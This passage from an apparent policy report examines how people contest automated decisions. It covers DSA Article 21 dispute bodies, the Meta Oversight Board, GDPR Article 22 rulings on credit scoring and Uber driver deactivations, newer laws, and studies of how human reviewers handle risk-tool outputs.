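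Before ruling on a case, User Rights forwards the complainant's explanation to the platform, which can then reverse its own decision. Platforms did so in 35.8 percent of completed cases. The share was over half at one platform and about 2 percent at another.

There is much less evidence that rulings have changed a system. The Slovak organisation digiQ filed disputes over hate speech in Slovak, most of which platforms' automated filters had missed or nobody had assessed. The Centre sided with digiQ in 84 percent of the cases it reviewed, which points to a weakness in how the platforms handle Slovak. The Centre passed these disputes to EU regulators for a report on systemic risks. Hughes (2026), the Centre's chief executive, argues in *The DSA’s Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* that decisions taken together reveal recurring faults even if platforms ignore individual ones. Neither his article nor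 the Centre's report identifies a classifier, threshold or rule that a platform changed as a result, so on this evidence the disputes have produced some corrected cases and a useful record.

On 13 November 2026 the European Commission published an outside study of the whole arrangement. Its summary in the European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA* identifies five problem areas:

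- which moderation decisions are eligible for review
- how platforms and dispute settlement bodies exchange case information
- how platforms tell users that the bodies exist
- what fees the bodies charge
- whether platforms implement the decisions

The study calls the mechanism "operational and developing" and says its effectiveness depends on clearer law, more consistent procedures, better technical links and good-faith cooperation. It does not assess whether any platform has broken the law. The failure to tell users about dispute settlement may be the simplest problem to fix. The ODS Network describes one platform that mentions it only behind a link labelled "Information for people in the EU". That link opens a banner, which leads to the Commission's website. In December 2026 the Commission invited public comments for its evaluation of the DSA, which will also cover dispute settlement,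 according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026).

### The experiment behind Article 21

The case for outside review rests partly on a laboratory game. In *Using experimental evidence to improve delegated enforcement*, Fiala and Husovec (2022) used the game to test whether outside review could stop platforms from removing too much lawful content. They argue that platforms remove too much because the law punishes them for leaving illegal material up but rarely for taking lawful material down. In an earlier test they cite, a researcher posted an out-of-copyright text from 1871 on websites and sent the hosts a false copyright claim. Seven of ten Dutch providers took the text down.

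Fiala and Husovec recruited 148 students at Tilburg University and paired them as platform and creator. The platform player had 15 seconds to say whether a maze had a solution, where "yes" stood for removing a post and "no" for leaving it up. The creator had 30 seconds with the same maze and lost 4 tokens whenever the platform player said "yes", right or wrong. The platform player lost nothing directly for a wrong "yes", but each wrong "no" added ten percentage points to their risk of losing everything they had earned in that set of five rounds.

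In the control version, a creator could pay 2 tokens to complain, but the computer passed on only a quarter of the complaints. Each complaint that got through cost the platform player 1 token and gave that player a chance to change the answer. The other version added a review body that always knew the right answer. If the first complaint failed, the creator could pay 5 tokens to appeal to this body. When the creator won, the platform player had to reverse the decision and pay the creator 8 tokens.

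In the control game, a wrongful removal harms the creator but costs the platform player almost nothing, so the decision threshold is close to zero and removing every doubtful post is safest. The review body makes the platform player bear that harm. If every wronged creator goes to it, a wrongful removal costs the platform player 8 tokens. Players start each round with 10 tokens, so a ten-percentage-point risk to five rounds' earnings, or 50 tokens, is worth about 5 tokens. The threshold therefore rises to 8/(8 + 5), or about 0.6.

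The results, from the last 15 rounds, fit this pattern:

| | Without the review body | With the review body |
|---|---|---|
| First decisions that wrongly removed | 30% | 19% |
| First decisions that wrongly left up | 12% | 18% |
| All first decisions that were wrong | 42% | 37% |
| Final outcomes that were correct | 58% | 75% |

The fall in wrongful removals was statistically significant, but the rise in the opposite error narrowly missed significance, and the fall in total errors was not significant. The prospect of review therefore changed the balance between the two errors more clearly than it improved overall accuracy. First decisions became significantly more accurate on easy mazes, from 61 to 74 percent correct, but not on hard ones, where extra effort could help little in the 15 seconds allowed.

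Most of the improvement in final outcomes came from the review body's own rulings. Creators appealed to the body in 90 of the 97 cases where they could, and won 58 times. They also complained more often at the first stage, after 44 percent of removals instead of 12 percent. Platform players earned less and creators earned more, with no significant change in total earnings.

The experiment shows that outside review can move a threshold through incentives alone, which none of the field evidence on Article 21 shows. But Fiala and Husovec programmed the body never to make mistakes, so some of the gain in final accuracy follows from the design. Reviewers may also reasonably disagree about whether a joke is hateful, but not about whether one of the experiment's mazes has a solution. Fiala and Husovec also warn that excessive penalties could make platforms leave up content they should remove.

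### Binding rulings and the fee debate

The Commission's 2020 draft of the DSA kept the two features on which the experiment depended. Rulings would bind the platform, and complainants would pay a fee that the platform reimbursed if they won. In the final law, lawmakers made the rulings non-binding after experts warned that binding ones could privatise the work of the courts. They also allowed only a nominal fee for users and did not require one.

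In practice the fee has disappeared. Sullivan and colleagues report that Appeals Centre Europe announced a five-euro fee but never collected it, and that the Italian body dropped its ten-euro fee. Hungary abolished a fee of about ten euros in March 2026. Users choose which body hears their dispute, so bodies that charge will lose users to free ones. Platforms now pay for the proceedings whether they win or lose.

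Sullivan and colleagues argue that this rewards the number of disputes rather than the quality of decisions. They are affiliated with the Digital Trust & Safety Partnership, whose members pay these fees, but their reasoning about incentives is sound within its limits. In the experiment, a player acting as the platform paid only when it was wrong. If a platform pays the same fee whether a removal was correct or wrongful, the fee gives it no reason to prefer the correct decision. Because the platform may also ignore the ruling, losing a dispute may have no further consequences for it.

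Eder and colleagues think platforms still have an incentive to moderate well, because better moderation should lead to fewer disputes and lower fees. This works if users mostly complain about real mistakes, but a platform could also save money by telling fewer people that the review bodies exist.

It is uncertain whether free filing has brought in many weak complaints. In the experiment, where complaining cost more than the removed post was worth, 64 percent of complaints to the review body succeeded. The Centre charges nothing and overturned 59 percent of the decisions it reviewed. The two settings differ too much to compare properly, but neither figure suggests a flood of baseless claims among the cases that reach review. At the screening stage, however, nearly half of the disputes sent to the Centre were ineligible, and User Rights rejected 4,281 of 8,749. A small fee might deter some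 of these, but it would also deter people with a good case and little money, and Hungary cited access as its reason for abolishing the charge. Fiala and Husovec suggest that charities could bring small cases for users, or that a government or an NGO could pay part of the cost.

### The Oversight Board's rulings and recommendations

The Oversight Board is a forerunner of the dispute settlement bodies. Meta created and funded the Board, and a trust that administers it gave a grant to help set up Appeals Centre Europe, according to Tech Policy Press' *What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act Out-of-Court Dispute*. Hughes was the Board's founding director before moving to the Centre.

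The Board's ruling on a case, for example that Meta must restore a post, binds the company. The Board also recommends changes to Meta's policies and enforcement. Meta has committed to responding to each recommendation within 60 days, but it decides whether to make the change. Appeals Centre Europe does not include such recommendations in its decisions.

Meta had responded to 326 Oversight Board recommendations by the end of 2025, according to its *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that the company has committed to implement, or explore implementing, 80 percent of the Board's recommendations. The Board counts 75 percent of its more than 300 recommendations as implemented, according to a blog post about its five-year report, *Meta Oversight Board Marks Five Years, Will Review Account Decisions in 2026* (Mr Branding, 2025).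 The two figures don't confirm each other, because Meta's includes recommendations it has only agreed to consider.

Both figures come from the parties themselves, not from an outside audit. In Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*, a public table last updated in August 2026, the company assigns each recommendation a status. "Complete" can mean that Meta carried out only the part it agreed with. The appendix to Meta's report for the second half of 2025 (Meta, 2026) lists 21 recommendations as complete, 49 as in progress and 17 as long term. The Board sometimes states what proof it will accept. For instance, it asked that moderators see every image in a post before judging one of them, and said it would consider this done when Meta gave it internal documents showing the change. This is a real check on Meta, but the Board still depends on evidence that Meta chooses to supply.

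Some recommendations have changed how Meta's systems work. After a case about a cartoon of the Colombian police, Meta built a system to detect spikes that suggest it is removing a large volume of harmless content. Most appeals don't include this step of looking for a pattern behind a single error. The Board has since asked for a similar system for symbols that Meta associates with dangerous organisations, and Meta is assessing whether this is feasible.

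Measured effects are rarer. Instagram posts with the Iranian protest slogan *marg bar Khamenei* rose by 29 percent after a Board ruling in 2022. The ruling may well have caused the increase, but it could also be that more people wanted to write the slogan. Turner credits the Board's guidance with improving the notices sent to users whose content Meta removes after a government report. Over a year, the share of these users whom Meta notified rose by 9 percent on Facebook and 16 percent on Instagram. Better notices make removals easier to contest but don't change the threshold for removing content.

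MLex's *Meta’s account bans raise human-rights concerns, its Oversight Board says* (2026) reports that the Board issued its first ruling on account bans in June 2026, calling for a fair appeals process and more consistent treatment.

### A threshold that Meta reset itself

In January 2025, Meta announced changes to allow more content. One was to require its systems to have greater confidence that a post broke the rules before removing it. Meta raised this decision threshold on its own authority.

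Meta also rewrote its rules on hateful conduct that month. In response, the Board asked Meta to identify how the new rules and their enforcement might harm LGBTQIA+ people, reduce those risks and report on progress every six months. It also asked Meta to remove the word "transgenderism" from the policy. Neither recommendation would restore the old threshold. Meta answered in June 2025 that it was assessing the feasibility of both, and its table still showed that answer in August 2026.

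Another recommendation is more relevant to the threshold. After a case about a veiled threat, the Board asked Meta to assess its accuracy every year, covering both the threats against human rights defenders it misses and the political speech it wrongly treats as threatening. People outside the company could use those two error rates to argue about where the threshold should be. Meta has been assessing the feasibility of the recommendation since July 2025.

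## The legal right to have a person review an automated decision

Article 22 of the GDPR entitles a person, in some circumstances, to human review, meaning that someone with the authority and information to change an automated decision reconsiders it. The article applies to a bank that refuses a loan or a company that cuts off a driver, and regulators and courts can enforce it. Article 21 of the Digital Services Act is narrower, since it covers only the moderation decisions of online platforms, and the platform may ignore the result of a dispute.

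### What Article 22 covers

Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to a decision about a person that rests solely on automated processing and has a legal effect or affects the person in a similarly significant way. Refusing a social benefit is a legal effect, according to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026). The GDPR's examples of a similarly significant effect are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human involvement.

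A ride-hailing company's software might deactivate any driver whose average rating is below 4.5. A driver who falls to 4.4 loses her income as soon as the software acts, so her case meets all three conditions. If an employee reads her file first and can keep her on, the decision is no longer solely automated and Article 22 does not apply. Under guidelines that EU data protection authorities adopted in 2017, the employee's involvement must be meaningful and "not a token review".

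A company may make solely automated decisions only when a contract with the person makes them necessary, a law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, state their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. The Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed in 2023 that a decision outside these exceptions is unlawful even if nobody objects.

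Article 22 therefore contains both a prohibition and a right to contest. The prohibition concerns how a company operates, and a regulator can enforce it by ordering the company to stop. The right to contest concerns a decision about one person. Bayamlioğlu, in *The right to contest automated decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation*, treats that right as the article's core remedy and as a form of due process. But Article 22 sets no deadline or procedure for using it and does not specify what makes a decision wrong. The driver can argue that a passenger confused her with someone else. The wording does not stop her from also arguing that 4.5 is too strict, but it does not require the company to give her reviewer any power over the cut-off. The GDPR comes closest to addressing the threshold in Recital 71, an explanatory passage that asks companies to use statistical procedures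 that keep the risk of errors low. Recitals guide interpretation but are not binding by themselves.

### Credit scores and the duty to explain

Often one company computes a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a bank a poor score for a woman, and the bank refused her a loan. When she asked SCHUFA how it had reached the score, the agency described its method in general terms but kept the weights of the factors secret, arguing that it only supplied information and the bank made the decision.

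The Court of Justice rejected this argument in December 2023 (case C-634/21). It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could not get an explanation from either company, because the lender does not know how the agency calculated the score and the agency would have no duty to tell her.

The ruling brings credit agencies under Article 22, but it is usually the bank that makes the value tradeoff, when it sets its cutoff for refusing loans. Suppose an agency puts an applicant's chance of default at 12 percent and the bank refuses everyone above 10 percent. By the formula for thresholds, the bank behaves as if a default were nine times as bad as turning away a borrower who would have repaid. The agency can explain its 12 percent estimate, but only the bank can explain or change the 10 percent cutoff.

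A second ruling, in February 2025, dealt with what the explanation must contain (case C-203/22). A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The GDPR entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice held that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. A complex formula is not enough, because she could not understand it. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation.

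The Court of Justice also suggested that a company might meet the duty by telling the person to what extent different data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, so Huang and Grote's objections apply to it. Bayamlioğlu expects technical complexity and commercial secrecy to hinder individual explanations like this, and proposes adding institutional oversight and outside scrutiny of the algorithm.

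### Two reviewers and a "symbolic act"

The best-known test of "solely" concerns the ride-hailing company Uber. In April 2021 an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to reinstate drivers it had dismissed over alleged fraud, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). Uber had not appeared to defend the claim, so the court ruled by default without hearing the company's account of its review process. The order applied only to those drivers and did not require Uber to change its fraud software.

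Uber did defend a parallel case brought by four other drivers. It said that its software applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud, and that two employees then investigated each case and had to agree before an account was closed. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* reports that the court of first instance accepted this as meaningful human intervention.

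On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion about three of the four drivers. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber had not shown how its employees influenced those three decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers or heard their side. The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, which made real human involvement plausible. Fountain Court (2023), whose author advised the drivers' lawyer, quotes the court's finding that the other three reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act".

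The two courts judged the same procedure but differed in how much proof they wanted from Uber. The appeal court's emphasis on an interview makes sense, because an interview can bring in facts that the software never had. The test is still modest, because it didn't require proof that the two employees had ever overruled the software, and Uber could have met it by interviewing more drivers and keeping better notes, without changing any fraud rule.

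The appeal court also ordered Uber to tell the three drivers which factors it took into account and how much weight each generally carried. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Netherlands Uber Ola found to violate drivers rights* reports that in linked cases the court required Uber to disclose how automated decisions and profiling affect the allocation of work, and Ola, a competitor, to disclose its drivers' earnings profiles and "fraud probability scores". Both companies objected that this would reveal trade secrets, but the court said they could protect those secrets without withholding everything.

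These rights to an explanation applied only to fully automated decisions. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, criticises this limit because an algorithm can be crucial to a decision that a person formally makes. He prefers the reading of Austria's data protection authority, which in 2020 granted a request for information about a decision that was not fully automated. On the Amsterdam court's reading, a company that adds a real human reviewer avoids both the prohibition and this duty to explain. The driver may then get a better decision but have less information to challenge it with.

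In October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber had still not given two drivers the explanation it had been ordered to provide, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* by ADCU, the drivers' union that backed the case. Uber had sent more information about the human review, which the appeal court had already dismissed as symbolic, but nothing about the automated part. It owed the drivers €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day it failed to comply. The judge wrote that Uber might be deliberately withholding information to avoid giving an insight into its business model.

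### From 171 French drivers to an €825 million fine

Complaints to regulators were a separate route. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained to the French data protection authority on behalf of Uber drivers. The EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary from the board of EU data protection authorities, puts the number of drivers at 171. The organisation added to the complaint in 2021. Because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam, the case passed to the Dutch authority, which began investigating in April 2021, according to Taylor Wessing's *Dutch DPA imposes record breaking fine of EUR 290 million*.

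The complaint led to three fines. The Dutch authority fined Uber €10 million in December 2023 for informing drivers poorly and €290 million in July 2024 for sending their data to the United States. On 21 August 2026 it announced a third fine of €824,990,000 for automated decisions between 2018 and 2022 and for not telling drivers enough about them.

This last fine concerns different conduct from what the appeal court examined in 2023. *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French authority CNIL, lists the deactivations at issue. Uber's systems temporarily blocked drivers suspected of fraud, and temporarily or permanently blocked drivers with low ratings. The regulators found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions, so the Dutch authority didn't have to decide how much review is enough.

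Uber disputes part of this. *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (Sterling) reports the company's position that fraud suspensions were usually brief, that it never automated permanent deactivations, and that the fine is disproportionate because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes other years and all fraud suspensions. The regulator has not published its own total, according to *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026). The size of the fine depends on Uber's size as well as its conduct. It is about 1.85 percent of the company's 2025 turnover, and the law allows up to 4 percent.

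Uber has appealed, and no court had issued a final decision when the EDPB published its summary in October 2026. The fine does not compensate the drivers. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them obtain their data, is preparing a class action to seek compensation for them.

### What changed at Uber, and when

The EDPB also states in its summary that Uber has stopped the violations. Uber told the Associated Press that the regulator had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago" and that drivers now have human review and a chance to appeal (ABC News, *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026)). If both accounts are right, this counts as a system change.

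The date is harder to establish. The regulators' summaries give 2022 as the end of the conduct, but that may only be when the investigation stopped. In its 2023 decision on transparency, the Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, counted the violations up to 30 June 2022 because it had completed its investigation report that day. The 2022 date in the new case could have the same origin. Accounts of what Uber stopped doing also differ. Sterling reports that the company denies ever automating permanent deactivations, while Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights*, reports that it says it no longer uses automated systems alone for them. The difference may only reflect a reporter's paraphrase.

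Uber made the change years before the fine of August 2026, so the fine cannot have caused it. The 2020 complaint, the investigation that began in April 2021 and the drivers' lawsuits all came early enough to have contributed. Investigators' questions are a plausible cause, as are bad publicity and Uber's own commercial reasons. No published document links the change to any of these.

It is also unclear whether the change affected the value tradeoff. The regulator objected to software making the decision alone. Rijo explains that the GDPR does not prohibit scoring or deactivating drivers. Nobody has reported that Uber changed its rating cut-off or its fraud rules. Having an employee review a driver's score before deactivation reduces wrongful deactivations only if the employee sometimes disagrees with the software.

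A newer lawsuit challenges Uber's pay and ride allocation system itself. In WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, the summary of a Dutch collective action, a foundation argues that Uber breaches Article 22 whenever its software sets a driver's pay for a ride or chooses who is offered it. The foundation asks the court to order Uber to stop, destroy the personal data used in its pricing and allocation models, and pay damages. The class covers drivers in seven countries since December 2020. Economists hired by the foundation estimate that 48 percent of the drivers in a Dutch dataset came to earn less per hour, losing €7,508 a year on average. The estimate is preliminary, and the summary does not give the average effect on all drivers, including those who earned the same or more. If the court accepts the argument, Article 22 would cover decisions that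 Uber makes on every ride, which employees could hardly check one by one. Uber would then have to find an applicable exception or redesign how it sets pay.

### Newer versions of the right

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 by rewriting it as a list of situations in which automated decisions are allowed. The proposal would also let a company rely on the contract exception even when a person could have made the decision. Rijo's explainer of October 2026 still describes the original article as the law in force.

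Other laws keep the basic idea and change when it applies or what follows from it:

| Law | Decisions covered | What the person gets | Must the deployer alter the system after a successful challenge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated, with a significant effect | A prohibition or, under the contract and consent exceptions, human intervention, a say and a right to contest | No, though a regulator can order changes |
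| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Solely automated, with a significant effect | Information, a say, human intervention and a right to contest | No, though a regulator can order changes |
| California privacy rules | Significant decisions made without human involvement | Notice, information and, with exceptions, an opt-out or a human appeal | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Based on the output of certain high-risk systems, even if a person decides | An explanation | No |
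| EU Platform Work Directive, Articles 10 and 11 | Taken or supported by software, about platform workers | An explanation, a review with a deadline, and correction or compensation | Yes, if appropriate, when the decision infringed the worker's rights |

The United Kingdom now allows significant automated decisions by default, where it previously restricted them. Under Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, in force since 5 February 2026, tight restrictions remain only for sensitive data. The company must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A British ride-hailing company can therefore let software deactivate a driver without showing that a contract requires it or that the driver consented, provided it has another lawful basis for using the driver's data and offers these safeguards afterwards. Article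 22A defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement. Article 22D lets a minister specify by regulation what counts as meaningful, and a definition that included slight involvement would remove the safeguards from many decisions.

Human review can come before or after a decision, and the timing makes a practical difference. Suppose software flags 1,000 drivers for fraud and 200 of them are innocent. If the company blocks all 1,000 and reviews only those who ask, and a quarter of the innocent drivers ask, at most 50 get their accounts back. If an employee has to decide before each block, all 200 have some chance of keeping their income, but the company pays for 1,000 reviews and the 800 real fraudsters keep driving until their cases are decided. The timing of review is therefore itself a value tradeoff, and the UK rules leave it to the company.

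From 1 January 2027, rules from California's privacy regulator generally require a business to let people opt out if it lets software make significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment or healthcare. The business can avoid this by offering an appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. An opt-out removes one person from the system but doesn't fix the system's errors for everyone else. For hiring and allocating work, the business may refuse the opt-out if its system works for the intended purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. This gives the business some reason to check the system as a whole, but an individual complaint does not trigger that check.

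Colorado is still writing the detailed rules for its Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Act, which provides for disclosure, correction of personal data and reconsideration. The state's Department of Law published an interim draft on 6 October 2026. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student who commented on the draft, argues in Contestability's *Making review rights usable* that people learn too little from being told only the categories of data used. An applicant who learns that an employer considered "employment information" has nothing to investigate, but if she learns that the employer counted four months of relevant experience and required twelve, she can dispute the count or how the employer applied the requirement. Thornhill also wants companies to record, at the time of the review, what the human reviewer actually considered. Such records would have settled the argument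 about Uber's two employees much faster. The department has not said it will adopt these proposals.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act addresses Metikoš's complaint about decisions that people make with the help of software. It gives people badly affected by such a decision the right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits. It does not include a right to have the decision reviewed or changed, so the person has to take the explanation to another channel. The Act as adopted in 2024 made Article 86 applicable from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules that define high-risk systems, to December 2027 at the latest for these uses. The right depends on the system being high-risk, so it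 is doubtful that anyone can use it until those rules apply.

The Platform Work Directive provides the strongest protections. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. Under Article 10, only a human may restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, so a platform can't use a contract or the worker's consent to justify automating the kind of account block for which the Dutch authority fined Uber. Article 11 entitles workers to an explanation of any decision that software takes or supports, and to a review on request. The platform must reply to the request in writing within two weeks, with precise reasons. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within a further two weeks or, if that is impossible, pay adequate compensation.

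The company must also take steps to prevent such decisions in future, including, where appropriate, changing the system or no longer using it. Under none of the other laws in the table does a single successful complaint trigger this duty. In the low-rating example, a review might find that the company deactivated the driver because passengers gave her low ratings over her ethnicity. The directive would then require the company to restore her account and to prevent similar decisions, because passengers may be rating other drivers in the same way.

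Article 10 also provides some of the evidence for a wider challenge. At least every two years, platforms must evaluate how decisions taken or supported by software affect workers. They must involve the workers' representatives and give them the results, which the representatives could use to argue about a cut-off. If the evaluation reveals a high risk of discrimination or an infringement of rights, the platform has the same duty to fix the system.

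These rights do not depend on being an employee. That matters in the Netherlands, where the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held in January 2026 that Uber drivers are independent contractors, according to *The EU Platform Work Directive* (Bastiaansen and Bruccoleri, 2026). But Article 11 excludes people who count as business users under an older EU regulation on online platforms, so some self-employed workers may lose the right to a review.

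The duty to change the system also has weak points. The platform conducts the review and is the first to judge whether it infringed a right and whether a modification is appropriate. A cut-off that drivers merely consider too strict may not infringe any right. A directive binds governments rather than companies, so drivers in a country that missed the deadline generally cannot rely on it against a platform in court. The duty is too new for anyone to know how often platforms will change their software after a successful complaint.

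## What human reviewers do with an algorithm's output

The laws on automated decisions depend on an employee who can review the software's output and change it. Uber's two fraud investigators formally had that role, but the Amsterdam appeal court saw no proof that they had made a difference in three of the four cases. Most research on how often reviewers make a difference comes from prisons, police work, courts and child welfare.

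Some reviewers are approvers, who decide whether to let an algorithm's output through before it takes effect. Others review appeals after the person affected has complained, so they know the result is disputed and usually have that person's side of the story. Nearly all the field evidence concerns approvers, so it applies to appeals only by analogy.

### What it takes to disagree

Suppose software flags a benefit claim as fraud and a caseworker has to confirm or reject the flag. She can reject it only if she has facts the software lacked or misread. She also has to know why it flagged the claim, or she can't tell which facts matter. She needs time to look, the authority to decide otherwise, and some assurance that her employer won't punish her for disagreeing. If any of these is missing, she will probably confirm the flag whether or not it is right.

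Automation bias means following a system's recommendation despite available information that contradicts it. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) describe two forms in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. Reviewers make omission errors when they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it, and commission errors when they act on a flag despite contrary evidence. The earlier research the paper reviews suggests that complex tasks and time pressure make automation bias worse, and that having to answer for one's decisions reduces it.

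People can also make the opposite error and ignore a useful tool, often after seeing it make a mistake. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. In 2020, Pennsylvania began requiring its criminal courts to consult a risk score at sentencing. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) examines how judges there resisted it. Probation officers had criticised the score as "an unnecessary burden in time, effort, and resources".

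The usual measure of what approvers do is the override rate, the share of outputs they change. It is as easy to misread as the overturn rate. Take a tool with two possible outputs that is wrong in a share e of cases, and suppose reviewers change a share a of the wrong outputs and a share b of the right ones. Then

override rate = ae + b(1 − e)

errors after review = (1 − a)e + b(1 − e)

If both kinds of error count equally, review helps only when ae is greater than b(1 − e), where e is the tool's error rate, a is the share of its errors that reviewers correct, and b is the share of its correct outputs that they wrongly change. If the tool is wrong in 10 percent of cases, a reviewer who corrects half of its errors does more harm than good once she changes more than about 5.6 percent of the correct outputs. An override rate of 5 percent could mean that reviewers found every error of a very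 accurate tool, or that the tool was wrong in 30 percent of cases and reviewers left at least five-sixths of the errors uncorrected.

### Override rates in two Spanish risk tools

Catalonia's prisons have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate, among other things, the risk that an inmate will reoffend. Staff enter up to 43 risk factors, and the program returns a low, medium or high risk, which informs decisions about furlough and parole. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, about 750 people work with the tool, and about 100 of them are validators, who compare the result with the data and can choose a different risk level. The validators are approvers, since they act before anyone complains.

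Jordi Camps, the official responsible for rehabilitation, told AlgorithmWatch that the validators' decision matched the algorithm's in 95 percent of cases, "if not more". He told El País that staff changed the result in only 1 percent of cases, according to Pascual's *RisCanvi* (2021). The two statements are compatible, but both are remarks to journalists, not counts from the prison records.

Validators can check whether the tool's score fits an inmate's circumstances, but they can't know from a file who will reoffend. An override rate between 1 and 5 percent therefore may not mean that they are rubber-stamping the scores. AlgorithmWatch cites an outside researcher who found, from figures published in 2014, that more than four in five of the tool's predictions of reoffending had been wrong. But a wrong prediction doesn't necessarily mean that the validator should have changed the score. Suppose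 100 inmates each have a 20 percent chance of reoffending, and the tool rates them all as medium risk. About 80 of them won't reoffend, yet medium may have been the right label for all 100.

Staff may also agree with the tool because they would have reached the same result without it. Carlos Castillo, a computer scientist who has studied RisCanvi, told Pascual that people given the same 43 items predict about as well as the algorithm. He put the algorithm's AUC at 0.7, which means a randomly chosen reoffender scores higher than a randomly chosen non-reoffender 70 percent of the time.

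In *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment*, Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2024) asked participants to predict whether a released prisoner would be back in prison within two years. Participants could revise their answer after seeing the prediction of a machine-learning version of RisCanvi, a risk assessment tool. On average, the revised answers were closer to the algorithm's and slightly more accurate, though they did not affect anyone's parole. Participants with a background in data science, criminology or prison work did better than crowdworkers recruited online. In focus groups, professionals rejected full automation but valued the tool for double-checking difficult cases.

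More overrides would not necessarily favour inmates. RisCanvi tends to be more lenient than prison officials, according to ICREA's profile of the researcher Carlos Castillo Ocaranza, so officials who trusted it less might keep more people in prison.

Spain's police use another tool, VioGén, to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported abuse will be attacked again. Each of its five risk levels brings particular protective measures. Officers changed only about 5 percent of the scores, according to a 2022 audit by the consultancy Eticas that Martínez Cristóbal cites in *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano* (2026). He attributes this partly to heavy workloads and partly to the extra report an officer must write to justify a change.

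The rules also let officers raise a score but never lower it. This restriction is itself a value tradeoff, because officers can correct a score that understates the danger but not one that overstates it. It makes the 5 percent hard to compare with RisCanvi's figure, since VioGén's officers have to leave a score alone even when they think it is too high.

### Child-welfare screeners and a faulty score

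A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provides better evidence on whether approvers catch errors. Call workers at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from administrative records. When the estimated risk that a child would be removed from home reached 18, the tool labelled the case a mandatory investigation, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

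Some of the scores were wrong because the program miscalculated certain inputs in real time, for example by returning a zero where the records held something else. De-Arteaga and colleagues later worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with the scores the workers had seen and what the workers had done. They analysed 11,802 referrals, leaving out those the county was legally required to investigate.

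| What the worker saw | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| All cases labelled mandatory | 66% |
| Cases labelled mandatory that should not have been | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15, correct or too high | around 30% |
| Score of 11 to 15, too low | almost 60% |

Workers investigated cases with understated scores about twice as often as other cases with displayed scores in the same range, so they were not following the score blindly. They were worse at noticing overstated scores. In most of the range, an inflated score made little difference to what they did, and they investigated more than half of the cases wrongly labelled mandatory. Some of those investigations may have been justified, because a worker could have had other grounds for concern.

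Social workers' findings on their visits support the screeners' judgment. Among investigated referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for services in more than half of those with an understated score, but in only 15 percent of the rest. The tool was also useful. The county investigated about 45 percent of referrals both before and after introducing it, but the share of investigations that led to services or connected to an open case rose from 37 to 44 percent.

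De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why the workers did well, though a retrospective study can't separate their effects. The workers had the information from the call and could open the county's records, which still held the correct values. They had also screened calls before the tool existed, so they knew how to judge a case without it, while newer colleagues may not know how. The tool didn't explain its scores. An explanation that listed the inputs might have exposed the fault or persuaded workers that they didn't need to open the records.

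These workers were approvers. The study counted a score as wrong if it differed from what the same model would have produced with the right inputs. The workers therefore showed that they could make up for bad data, but not that they could detect a flaw in the model itself. Their overrides also did not repair the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues write that workers might have detected the glitch had they seen the inputs, which implies that they were correcting its effects without knowing it was there.

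### Green's case against human oversight

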